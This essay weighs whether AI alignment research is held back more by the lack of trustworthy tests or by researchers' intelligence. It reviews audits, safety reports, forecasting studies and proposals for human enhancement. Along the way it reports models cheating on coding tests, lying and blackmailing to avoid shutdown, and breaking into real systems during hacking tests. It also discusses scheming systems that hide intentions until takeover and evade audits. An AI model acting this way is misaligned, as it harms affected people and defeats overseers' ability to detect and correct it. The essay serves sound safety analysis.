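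Automating alignment research doesn't remove the need for a trustworthy test. *Automation collapse* (Irving et al., 2024) considers an AI system that invents a new alignment method, which people then check only by experiment. Their confidence in the method depends on why those experiments would catch an unsafe result, so they need the same kind of safety case (a written argument that a system is safe) as for a method invented by humans. The alternative is to check the AI's own reasoning about why the method works, which may be much harder. Automated researchers like those in Anthropic's two experiments could supply thousands of methods without making any of these arguments easier.

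### The case for learning from survivable failures

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, was nervous about alignment in early 2025. Models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were cheating on coding tests and lying, and many would blackmail people in a test scenario to avoid being shut down. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) reports that alignment improved within the year. In automated audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5 was better still. A modest amount of new training material reduced behaviour such as blackmail to essentially zero.

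One of Leike's examples fits poorly with Wentworth's picture of the dashboard. Leike's team found that one dataset was making Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested, so they removed that dataset. If training had only taught the model to hide its faults during tests, it should have misbehaved more once it was less aware of being tested. The final model was less aware of tests and also less misaligned. This is encouraging, although Leike calls the audits very imperfect, and one model isn't enough to show that fixes generally work this way.

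Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes a more confident researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough. He argues that people "can fail at it many times and still be OK", learning each time. He assumes that no single new model will give its owner, or itself, a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models need enormous amounts of capital, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far progressed smoothly.

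Smooth progress in the past is weak evidence that progress will stay smooth once AI does much of the research. The sudden change in OpenAI's pretraining loss in early 2026 shows that at least one measure can depart from its trend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Garriga-Alonso's assumption may well hold for the next few models, but a plan for future systems needs it to hold every time.

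Developers did survive several failures in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In all these tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that released models have.

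After its four incidents, Anthropic investigated, told the people affected and changed its practices, much as Garriga-Alonso would predict. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both flaws in reports on earlier models, but knowing about them was not enough to prevent the break-ins.

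Anthropic also took about seven months to find one of them, a break-in from January. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that included the break-in, which staff found only in August. They then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. People can learn from a failure only if they notice it before the damage becomes irreversible, and this one went unnoticed for months even though the model wasn't trying to hide what it had done.

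### Catch, rewind and retrain

*Putting up Bumpers*, by Samuel Bowman of Anthropic, proposes a way to align AI systems by learning from failures. The developer trains a model and audits it in many largely independent ways, such as examining its internal activity and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If any audit finds signs of misalignment, the developer looks for the cause, returns to an earlier point in training and tries again. The developer also keeps monitoring the model after release. Bowman expects about half a dozen good auditing methods to be enough for systems roughly as capable as human experts, and thinks a deeper understanding of alignment would take too long to develop.

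The plan assumes that some known technique will detect dangerous misalignment and that ordinary training often produces an aligned model. A simple calculation shows why the second assumption matters. Let a be the share of training attempts that produce an aligned model and m the chance that a misaligned one passes every audit. If aligned models always pass, the chance that the first model to pass is misaligned is

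(1 − a) × m / [a + (1 − a) × m]

With m at 5 percent, the chance that the accepted model is misaligned is about 1 in 180 if nine in ten attempts produce an aligned model, 1 in 21 if half do, and almost 1 in 3 if only one in ten does. In the last case, the developer rejects most attempts because they are misaligned, and each new attempt is another chance for a misaligned model to pass.

Repetition can also increase m, because the changes that get a model past the audits may work by helping it evade them. Bowman thinks a developer with a full set of excellent, varied audits might repeat the process thousands of times without damaging them much. With two or three audits and bad luck, a handful of repetitions could be too many.

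He accepts that both assumptions probably start to fail for systems far better than people at reasoning. Such systems might get past the audits in ways no human tester would have tried. His plan is meant to produce AI researchers trustworthy enough to help with that later problem.

### Automating what people can check first

Leike has the same intermediate goal. He argues that people don't need to align a superintelligence themselves if they can build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he was optimistic about this partly because evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. Human researchers should be able to follow what a human-level model does because it works in their own field.

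Halberstadt (2026), in *Why I support prosaic alignment*, doubts that today's methods will work on superintelligence, but thinks they only have to work until AI can solve the theoretical problem. He points out that AI aligned with them has already proved the Riemann hypothesis without doing much harm. This is evidence that current methods can produce useful work from models with superhuman mathematical ability. However, mathematical proofs have a clear standard of correctness. If an AI proposed a solution to alignment, people would still have to judge whether its assumptions describe real systems.

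*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) divides alignment research by how its results can be checked. Some of it has a number to improve, such as a benchmark score. Much of the rest resembles biology or physics, where experimental results limit the plausible interpretations. Conceptual research, such as devising an overall safety strategy, can't be settled by experiments or proofs, so people have to judge it by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith considers humanity's record of judging conceptual work weak, so he wants to automate the research that experiments or proofs can check, and use a great deal of it to find better ways of judging conceptual research.

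For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then test whether physicists who know little string theory can reproduce those results using the AI and some method of oversight. Success would show that the method helps people reach correct answers they couldn't have judged alone. This kind of test would measure the predictive validity of oversight methods, but it would be harder to run in philosophy or forecasting, where experts disagree about the answers or don't yet have them.

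Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building a human-level automated alignment researcher won't require major conceptual advances. But he agrees that combining the evidence into a safety case is partly conceptual, and this is the step where Bowkis and colleagues expect undetected errors. They mainly disagree about whether people can do this step well enough, for systems about as capable as themselves, without much help from AI.

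Carlsmith also grants that nobody can safely give a superintelligence a real chance to take over, but he points out that people often predict things they haven't tested. For example, he can be confident before handing his acquaintance Bob a knife that Bob won't stab him. That confidence draws on long experience of people like Bob holding knives, whereas nobody has any experience of AI systems that could take over and chose not to. Carlsmith is right that prediction is possible without a test, but his example suggests that a good prediction needs a lot of background evidence.

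All these plans become more plausible if each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, so that people and trusted models can assess it. The assessments would still have to be very reliable. If each one has an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly passing a misaligned system, the chance of at least one such error over ten generations is 18 percent. A small increase in capability can also cause a large change in behaviour. A scheming system would have good reason to behave well until it expected a takeover to succeed, and a slight improvement could be enough to make it expect that.

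### How far to trust present assessments

Developers now publish something close to the overall safety assessments that Bowkis and colleagues describe. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. It argued that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities or to be severely misaligned without anyone knowing, and that its safeguards would probably catch much of what remained. The assessment relied partly on experience with earlier models, so it extrapolates from one generation to the next, as the plan requires.

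Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but more because the models' capabilities were limited than because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

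The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. If anything, that arrangement would probably soften criticism, so the remaining criticism deserves to be taken seriously.

Limited capabilities are a good reason to think today's models are safe, but that reason weakens as models become more capable, and it can't apply to systems defined by their ability to do irreversible harm. For those systems, developers would have to rely on alignment training, safeguards and monitoring, which METR trusted less. A year earlier, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had rated the risk from Anthropic's models "very low, but not fully negligible". The two reports define the risk differently, so their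 ratings are only roughly comparable, but a change from "very low" to "low" is what one would expect if capabilities are growing faster than the evidence of alignment.

More access for outsiders would help, but might not settle the matter. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up its research. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. People with good access to data about existing models couldn't agree on how those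 models had already affected the pace of research, and predicting how an unbuilt system would use power is harder.

### What the six signs can still show

The evidence could mean that the decisive question about future systems will go unanswered until it is too late, however many models come before them, or that each new model provides part of the answer. The table applies the six signs of a binding constraint to both readings.

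| Sign | No feedback until it is too late | Partial feedback from each new model |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback latency | Undefined, because no trusted verdict arrives in time | Months, including the time it takes to notice a failure |
| Cost per decisive test | Undefined, or as large as the harm from a failure | The cost of building, confining and studying a model |
| Response to new instruments | Visible only on proxies | Visible when an instrument reveals failures that earlier tests missed |
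| Returns to star researchers | Undefined, because nobody knows whose ideas are right | Measurable, but only after later models have tested the ideas |
| Backlog of untested ideas | Contains every idea, so its length is uninformative | Contains ideas that need a more capable model to test them |
| Lasting disagreement among experts | Observable, and should continue | Observable, and should narrow over time |

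On the first reading, latency and cost are undefined because there is no usable test. Citations can't be used in its place to identify star researchers, since they would reflect only whose untested ideas colleagues admire.

Expert disagreement is the only sign that doesn't require a test, and here it suggests that the field is limited by validation. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic describes current models as "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). Garriga-Alonso holds a similar view of current models but isn't very worried. They broadly agree about current models, which people can test, but not about future ones, which they can't. The two Princeton physicists disagreed about general relativity in the same way before new measurements became possible.

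There is also some evidence that disagreement is narrowing. According to Transformer, David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, partly because current models are better aligned than he had expected. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going very badly at 25 percent. The two estimates refer to different outcomes, but they would be closer together if the answer were known.

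Each reading seems right about a different kind of failure. New models provide feedback on carelessness, cheating and the reckless pursuit of a task, because these faults show up in tests and in use. Carlsmith notes that, as models have improved, it has also become possible to test ideas about deception that were once purely theoretical. But a system that behaves well only until it can take over would look the same in every generation before that point, unless researchers could detect its intentions by some other means.

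For faults that do appear, progress depends on how long people study each model before building the next. Suppose a company releases a new model every two months and takes seven months to notice a serious incident with one of them. By then, it will have released three more. Waiting longer between models would improve validation even without new ideas.

If an AI system hides its intentions, researchers need a way to evaluate it that doesn't depend on seeing it fail. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists the company's current methods as fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. All of them depend mainly on what a model does in situations that people have set up or observed. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, to track the structure a model acquires during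 training and use it to calculate how often the model would fail catastrophically. Developers could then train the model to reduce that rate without first seeing it fail.

A working tool of this kind would avoid the 3/n limit on ordinary testing, but Winer presents it as a hope, and the group still has many mathematical problems to solve. Able mathematicians, human or AI, could make progress on these now because they can check a proof or test an estimate on small networks. Validation may therefore limit alignment as a whole, while researcher ability limits the work of inventing better tests.

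## The proposal to make alignment researchers more intelligent

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that anyone alive is capable enough to solve alignment without trial and error. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online supplement, proposes making people more intelligent.

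Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is solvable in principle, but that people aren't yet intelligent enough for their belief that they have a solution to be strong evidence that they do. Alchemists wrongly believed they knew how to turn lead into gold, while physicists today do know how, by knocking particles out of the nucleus. Knowing how should feel different from mistakenly believing you know, but the alchemists couldn't tell the difference. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann could. Such people might notice when they were rationalising, correct for it, and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they won't.

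Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on ways to increase human intelligence, makes a more general argument in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (November 2025). He argues that people trying to make AI safe may get only one attempt, unlike those trying to make it more powerful, who can learn from failure and try again. Safety researchers therefore need theory and foresight most, so he expects extra intelligence to help alignment more than it helps the race to build AI.

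Yudkowsky and Soares, who advocate the plan, want governments to shut down frontier AI development first, because they don't think enhanced researchers could win a race against the AI companies. They think a large number of those researchers would then need years or decades to work on the problem. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, their appeal for collaborators, links to work on selecting or editing embryos, editing genes in adults, and connecting brains to computers. Anyone enhanced as an embryo would need about two decades to grow into a researcher. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is very uncertain whether such a plan would work, but present it as the most promising of several options that deserve investment.

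Benson-Tilsen also applies the reversal test. Making everyone less intelligent would surely not reduce the risk from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the best, so raising it should probably help. This is a reasonable argument that more intelligence would do some good, but it doesn't show that intelligence is the binding constraint, since the same test would favour more money, more time and better instruments.

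### What greater intelligence would have to achieve

A researcher's conviction that an untested idea will work is a proxy for a test, like a chemist's hunch about a molecule. The proposal amounts to the claim that greater ability would raise the predictive validity of such judgements enough for people to rely on them when they can't run the decisive test.

Suppose one proposed solution in 100 is right, and a researcher finds 90 percent of the right ones convincing. The chance that a solution she finds convincing is right then depends on how often wrong solutions convince her too.

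| Share of wrong solutions that convince her | Chance that a convincing solution is right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 4% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% |

Someone who falls for one wrong solution in five has to become 200 times harder to fool, falling for only one in 1,000, before her conviction is 90 percent reliable. Better ideas would make this easier. If one proposed solution in ten were right, falling for one wrong solution in 100 would be enough.

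For the plan to work, three things have to be true:

- The evidence people have, or can safely collect, is enough to tell a right solution from a wrong one.
- Greater intelligence makes confidence a better guide to the truth, even where nobody gets feedback.
- Other people can tell which researchers have reached the required level.

### Whether the evidence is sufficient

Intelligence can't extract information that the evidence doesn't contain. By Bayes' rule, an observation changes the odds that a system is aligned by the factor

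P(observation if aligned) / P(observation if scheming)

If scheming systems behave just like aligned ones until they can take over, this factor is 1 before then, so even a perfect reasoner who watched a system for years during that time would not change her odds that it is scheming.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the example of Einstein, who they say needed only the first quiet hints from experiment. But those hints included a precisely measured error in the predicted orbit of Mercury, and alignment researchers have nothing comparable for future systems.

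The advocates' better reply is that behaviour needn't be the main evidence. They want enhanced researchers to work out how to build a superintelligence from parts they understand, instead of training one and then guessing at its intentions. If people understood a system that well, they could predict its behaviour much as engineers predict the load a new bridge will carry. But engineers can do that because people have tested steel and concrete for generations, and nobody has tested the parts of a superintelligence. The plan therefore needs more experiments than the comparison with Einstein suggests, though some of them could probably be done on small, harmless systems.

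A forecasting contest weakly tests whether present evidence already favours one answer about long-term risk. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for predictions about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. If the evidence were clear to anyone with good enough judgement, the participants who did best on short-term questions should have leaned towards the same answer about long-term risks. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports correlations close to zero between short-term accuracy and beliefs about those risks. But only 38 short-term questions had known answers by then, and the participants differed little in accuracy. None of them was more intelligent than Einstein, so the advocates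 can also fairly say that the contest didn't test their claim.

### When experts can trust their judgement

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent much of their careers studying expert intuition, with Kahneman showing that it fails and Klein that it succeeds. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they found that they mostly agreed. Skilled intuition develops only when the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and people can learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback.

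Firefighters and chess players meet both conditions. Long-term political forecasters meet neither, and a study that followed highly educated experts for years found that their forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician often correctly predicted which patients on his ward would develop typhoid, because he infected them by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands.

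Kahneman and Klein agree that talent matters, since most dedicated chess players never become grandmasters. But in their account, talent determines how quickly and how far people learn from feedback, and even talented people still need the feedback. They also conclude that confidence is an unreliable guide to accuracy, because people feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy. An elegant theory of alignment that no experiment has tested is likely to produce this kind of confidence.

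Their conclusions concern quick intuitive judgements, whereas alignment theorists would spend years reasoning and checking each other's steps. But while a mathematical proof doesn't depend on anyone's intuition, deciding whether its assumptions describe a real AI system does, at least partly, and nobody has had a chance to practise that judgement.

### Intelligence and forecasting

More intelligent people make better predictions on average. Dawson, an economist at the University of Bath, studied people over 50 in England who estimated their own chances of living to certain ages. University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions* (2025) reports that the 2.5 percent with the lowest IQs made errors more than twice as large as the 2.5 percent with the highest. Genetic variants linked to intelligence were also associated with better predictions, which suggests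 that intelligence is part of the cause. Men with higher IQs also make smaller errors in predicting inflation, according to *IQ, Expectations, and Choice*.

Among people who are already able, the differences are smaller. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) followed 743 volunteers who forecast world events over two years in a contest run by a US intelligence agency. On one reasoning test, the volunteers scored about as well as students at MIT. The table shows how strongly several traits and working conditions were associated with accuracy.

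| Trait or condition | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Updating forecasts often | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent deliberating | 0.30 |
| Intelligence | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |

A correlation of 0.22 means that intelligence accounted for about 5 percent of the differences in accuracy. If the relationship stayed the same at much higher levels of intelligence, someone four standard deviations more intelligent than the average volunteer would be 0.88 standard deviations more accurate. That would move them from the middle of the group to about the 81st percentile, which is useful but far less than a 200-fold reduction in false convictions. The true relationship is probably stronger, because the volunteers differed less in intelligence than the public does and the tests were short. Nobody knows whether it strengthens or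 weakens at levels of intelligence beyond those of living people.

Updating often was the best single predictor of accuracy, but it depends on new information. A theorist thinking about a system that doesn't exist gets little of it compared with someone forecasting an election. The effect of intelligence also shrank with practice. The correlation between scores on an abstract reasoning test and accuracy fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50. Mellers and colleagues told the volunteers their accuracy scores throughout, so practice with feedback may have made up for some differences in intelligence. This gives the advocates some support, because intelligence might matter more in a field that offers no such practice.

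High accuracy in one area may not carry over to another, even for people with long records of success. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In the 2022 contest, superforecasters had given this only a 2.3 percent chance, and experts had given it 8.6 percent.

### Predicting the results of AI experiments

Forecasting elections is quite different from judging technical ideas. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used a closer task in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, which was to predict which of two competing ideas from AI papers had performed better in experiments. They recruited 25 researchers, five per topic, to judge 45 pairs on topics such as alignment and reasoning, and took a majority vote. The researchers got 22 pairs right, about what guessing would achieve. Even using only the best researcher on each topic, chosen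 with hindsight, raised the total to just 27. The sample is small and the pairs were difficult, but the researchers knew the subject and most had published on it.

Wen and colleagues also tested language models, before and after training them on the results of 6,000 earlier comparisons.

| Model | Accuracy before training on past results | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (weaker) | 45.0% | 53.7% |
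| GPT-4.1 (stronger) | 51.9% | 77.0% |

The stronger model did little better than chance until it was given the results of earlier ideas, and the weaker model improved little when given the same results. GPT-4.1's training data also included more recent research, which could explain part of its advantage. Still, Kahneman and Klein would expect this pattern if talent and feedback each make the other more valuable. Training on the results of past experiments can help even a small model. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that one with 8 billion parameters reached 77 percent accuracy on a different set of comparisons.

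More recent models need less help to predict results. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) had AI models propose changes to machine learning programs and predict how much each change would help or hurt before anyone ran it. Predictions from the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, explained 49 percent of the variation in results, and those from the weakest, Kimi K3, explained 13 percent. The square roots of these figures give correlations of 0.70 and 0.36. Under a simple bell-curve model, picking the idea Opus 5.5 ranked highest would capture about 70 percent of the gain from the best idea, and picking Kimi K3's top-ranked idea would capture about 36 percent. Longer reasoning improved the predictions of the three strongest models but not those of the other two.

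This is probably the best direct evidence for the proposal, because more capable predictors had higher predictive validity on ideas that nobody had tested. But the tasks came from old public competitions in well-studied areas, where the models could have learned from a large record of what works. The models' success also varied a lot between tasks, with GPT-6 Astra explaining 81 percent of the variation on one and 2 percent on another. Bansal and colleagues conclude that such predictions can help decide which experiments to run first but can't replace running them.

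### Recognising the best researchers

Even if a few enhanced people developed excellent judgement about alignment, others would still have to know whom to believe. In chess, wins and losses settle this. Firefighters also judge each other by results, such as how far fires spread under different captains. Researchers who can't check their results have to judge each other by reputation, publications or confidence. Studies of star scientists use similar measures when they count papers and citations.

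Reputation can be a poor guide to a researcher's judgment, even in fields where experiments give clear results. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2016) describes a study in which academics predicted the outcomes of experiments in psychology and economics. Full professors did no better than PhD students, and researchers with many publications and citations did no better than those with few.

A high rate of agreement among experts can also overstate how much they share a sense of what works. The AI researchers in Wen and colleagues' study agreed with the majority vote on their topic 75 percent of the time. But each researcher's own vote counted towards that majority, so five people guessing at random would agree with their majority 69 percent of the time.

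Advocates of the proposal can find some hope in chess. Kahneman and Klein note that Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters missed, yet weaker players could see that the star was right once he led them through the position. An enhanced researcher might explain a solution that ordinary researchers could follow but not have found. This works well for a proof but less well for a claim about how a future system will behave, because alignment researchers can't play out that behavior the way chess players can play out moves. Isaac Newton spent decades on alchemy, and his contemporaries could not have told from his ability alone which of his beliefs to trust.

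Yudkowsky and Soares argue that enhanced people would be much easier to trust than an AI system, because they would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else. They accept that people might worry about a power grab, and suggest choosing visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and giving them well-designed institutions. This seems right about motives, but a kind and honest researcher can still be wrong.

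### Practising on problems with hidden answers

One reply is that researchers don't need feedback on alignment itself. They could practise on problems whose answers are known but hidden from them, and employers could select whoever does best. For example, candidates could predict the results of unpublished alignment experiments, or try to work out an established scientific theory from the evidence available before its discovery.

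Forecasting research suggests that such selection can work quickly. After 25 questions, Mellers and colleagues could pick out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, and the gap stayed at about half a standard deviation for the rest of the two years. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015), from the same research group, reports that people chosen for top performance remained highly accurate on later questions across many topics. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75 percent of the differences in forecasters' accuracy. Specific skills, such as reasoning with probabilities and paying attention to how often similar events happen, predicted accuracy even among people of equal general intelligence, and schools can teach those skills today without gene editing.

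Problems with hidden answers can also train people for problems that allow only one attempt. John Wentworth mentions a workshop in which people had to plan complete solutions to levels of a puzzle game, Baba Is You, before making a move. They very reliably introduced an assumption that made the level easier, and insisted that the level was impossible without it. They could find out within minutes that they were wrong, so the exercise could teach people to notice the habit. A theorist who does the same with alignment might never find out.

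However, performance on practice problems is another proxy. Somebody has already solved every problem with a known answer, and the skill of solving those may not carry over to a problem that has defeated everyone. Checking that a researcher meets the required standard is also laborious. To show with 95 percent confidence that she falls for fewer than one wrong solution in 1,000, an examiner would need her to reject about 3,000 plausible wrong solutions in a row. Selecting researchers on problems with hidden answers should still produce noticeably better ones, but it can't certify that anyone's conviction could replace a decisive test.

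### Researchers who pursue separate directions

Some people think alignment already depends on a few rare individuals. Soares has argued that its researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many skilled researchers don't finish in a quarter of the time. In his experience, each person able to lead original work pursues a new direction, and assistants and colleagues can perhaps double that person's speed. If every direction needs 30 years of work, adding more leaders doesn't produce an answer sooner.

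Real directions would take different lengths of time, so extra leaders would help somewhat. If each direction takes anywhere from 20 to 40 years with equal probability, and every one eventually succeeds, the fastest of n independent leaders finishes after an average of

20 + 20 / (n + 1) years

One leader would need 30 years, and four would need 24. If the four could divide the work perfectly, they would need only seven and a half. On this view, a faster thinker would be worth more than another person of the same ability, which favours enhancement.

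But the calculation assumes that everyone recognises the right solution when the first leader finishes. Without a test, four leaders may end up with four rival solutions. The shortage of tests might also explain why researchers don't stack. When people can quickly see which approach works, they have a reason to drop their own and join it. Alignment theorists have no such reason. Able string theorists and their critics have similarly stayed apart for decades. Soares's observation is therefore just as consistent with a shortage of validation as with a shortage of talent.

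Wentworth describes a different problem in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024). He argues that newcomers drift towards problems with easy feedback, like a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. In his example, a new researcher called Alice takes on a central problem, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and leaves. Bob, also new, takes on an easier problem, has something to show after a few months and keeps his funding. Over time the field fills with people like Bob, whether or not their work matters. Wentworth also thinks many newcomers flinch from the hard problems within seconds of seeing them and find excuses afterwards.

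Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the skills of a recent physics PhD graduate, because they tend to see ways to approach problems that leave others stuck. Many people already have those skills, so he is asking for far less than Yudkowsky and Soares. No available test can show which of them is right about how much ability alignment needs.

Wentworth says he is assuming that most of the field is working on the wrong problems, and that many researchers would disagree. His description of the incentives is still plausible. Funders can see whether a researcher produced something but can't measure whether it makes humanity safer, so they reward output. This is a failure of validation, and recruiting physicists wouldn't fix it. A physicist may see a way to approach a problem, but that isn't evidence that the approach will work, and funders would still be unable to tell real progress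 from apparent progress.

### Institutions as the limit

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that alignment research is limited mainly by structural barriers rather than a lack of intelligence, and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. It criticizes the plan to automate alignment research, especially the hope that AI systems could do most of the work in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. This hope rests on the assumption that research output will rise with the systems' capabilities.

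The argument concerns AI researchers, but some of it should apply to enhanced humans. They too would need computing power, access to the most capable models, and organisations willing to act on unwelcome findings. Most importantly, they would need a halt to frontier AI that lasts for decades, and no institution exists to provide one. If governments could create such a halt, it would also give researchers of ordinary ability time for slower and better testing.

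Experiments with groups of AI agents suggest that whether intelligence or institutions matter more depends on the situation. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) finds that better rules helped more than greater intelligence when the rules removed a structural obstacle, such as one that kept private evidence out of the group's decision. In other cases, capable models made the rules unnecessary, or the rules failed because nobody could observe who broke them. Several of the test environments were artificial, so the results show what can happen but don't establish what limits alignment research.

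Benson-Tilsen replies to such objections that designing institutions, persuading the public and developing wisdom are also hard mental tasks, so more intelligent people would be better at them. He gives the same reply to the worry that many enhanced people would go to work on making AI more powerful. Intelligence would help with nearly everything, but to be the binding constraint it would have to help more per dollar than the alternatives, and soon enough. The worry about AI development is also more serious than he allows. He expects intelligence to favour alignment because alignment needs foresight most, but the field that needs ability most may not benefit from it most. Evidence from forecasters and language models suggests that able minds gain a lot from feedback, and people making AI more powerful have plenty of it.

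### Able people who invent tests

Able researchers may matter most if they work on validation itself. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the cues they were using. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. After confirming the findings with nurses at another hospital, researchers developed a course to teach new nurses the cues.

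A rare skill became a test that ordinary nurses could use. This was possible because the blood test eventually showed whether the nurses had been right. Alignment researchers can check their judgments in a similar way by planting flaws in present models, and theorists can check theirs with proofs and small networks. Inventing tests is therefore a part of alignment where able people can learn from their mistakes and others can see who is good at it.

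In the toy field, doubling either the hit rate or the number of tests raises successes from one a year to two. Able people who double both raise successes to four a year. Both improvements come from their ability, but someone measuring the field would attribute half of the gain to better validation.

Greater intelligence might well help people invent such tests, and recruiting and training researchers or using AI systems could help sooner. None of these removes the need to extrapolate from weaker systems to stronger ones, but a clever test can reduce it by measuring something that changes little as systems improve. Researchers can check whether that measurement stays stable by running the test on each new generation of systems.
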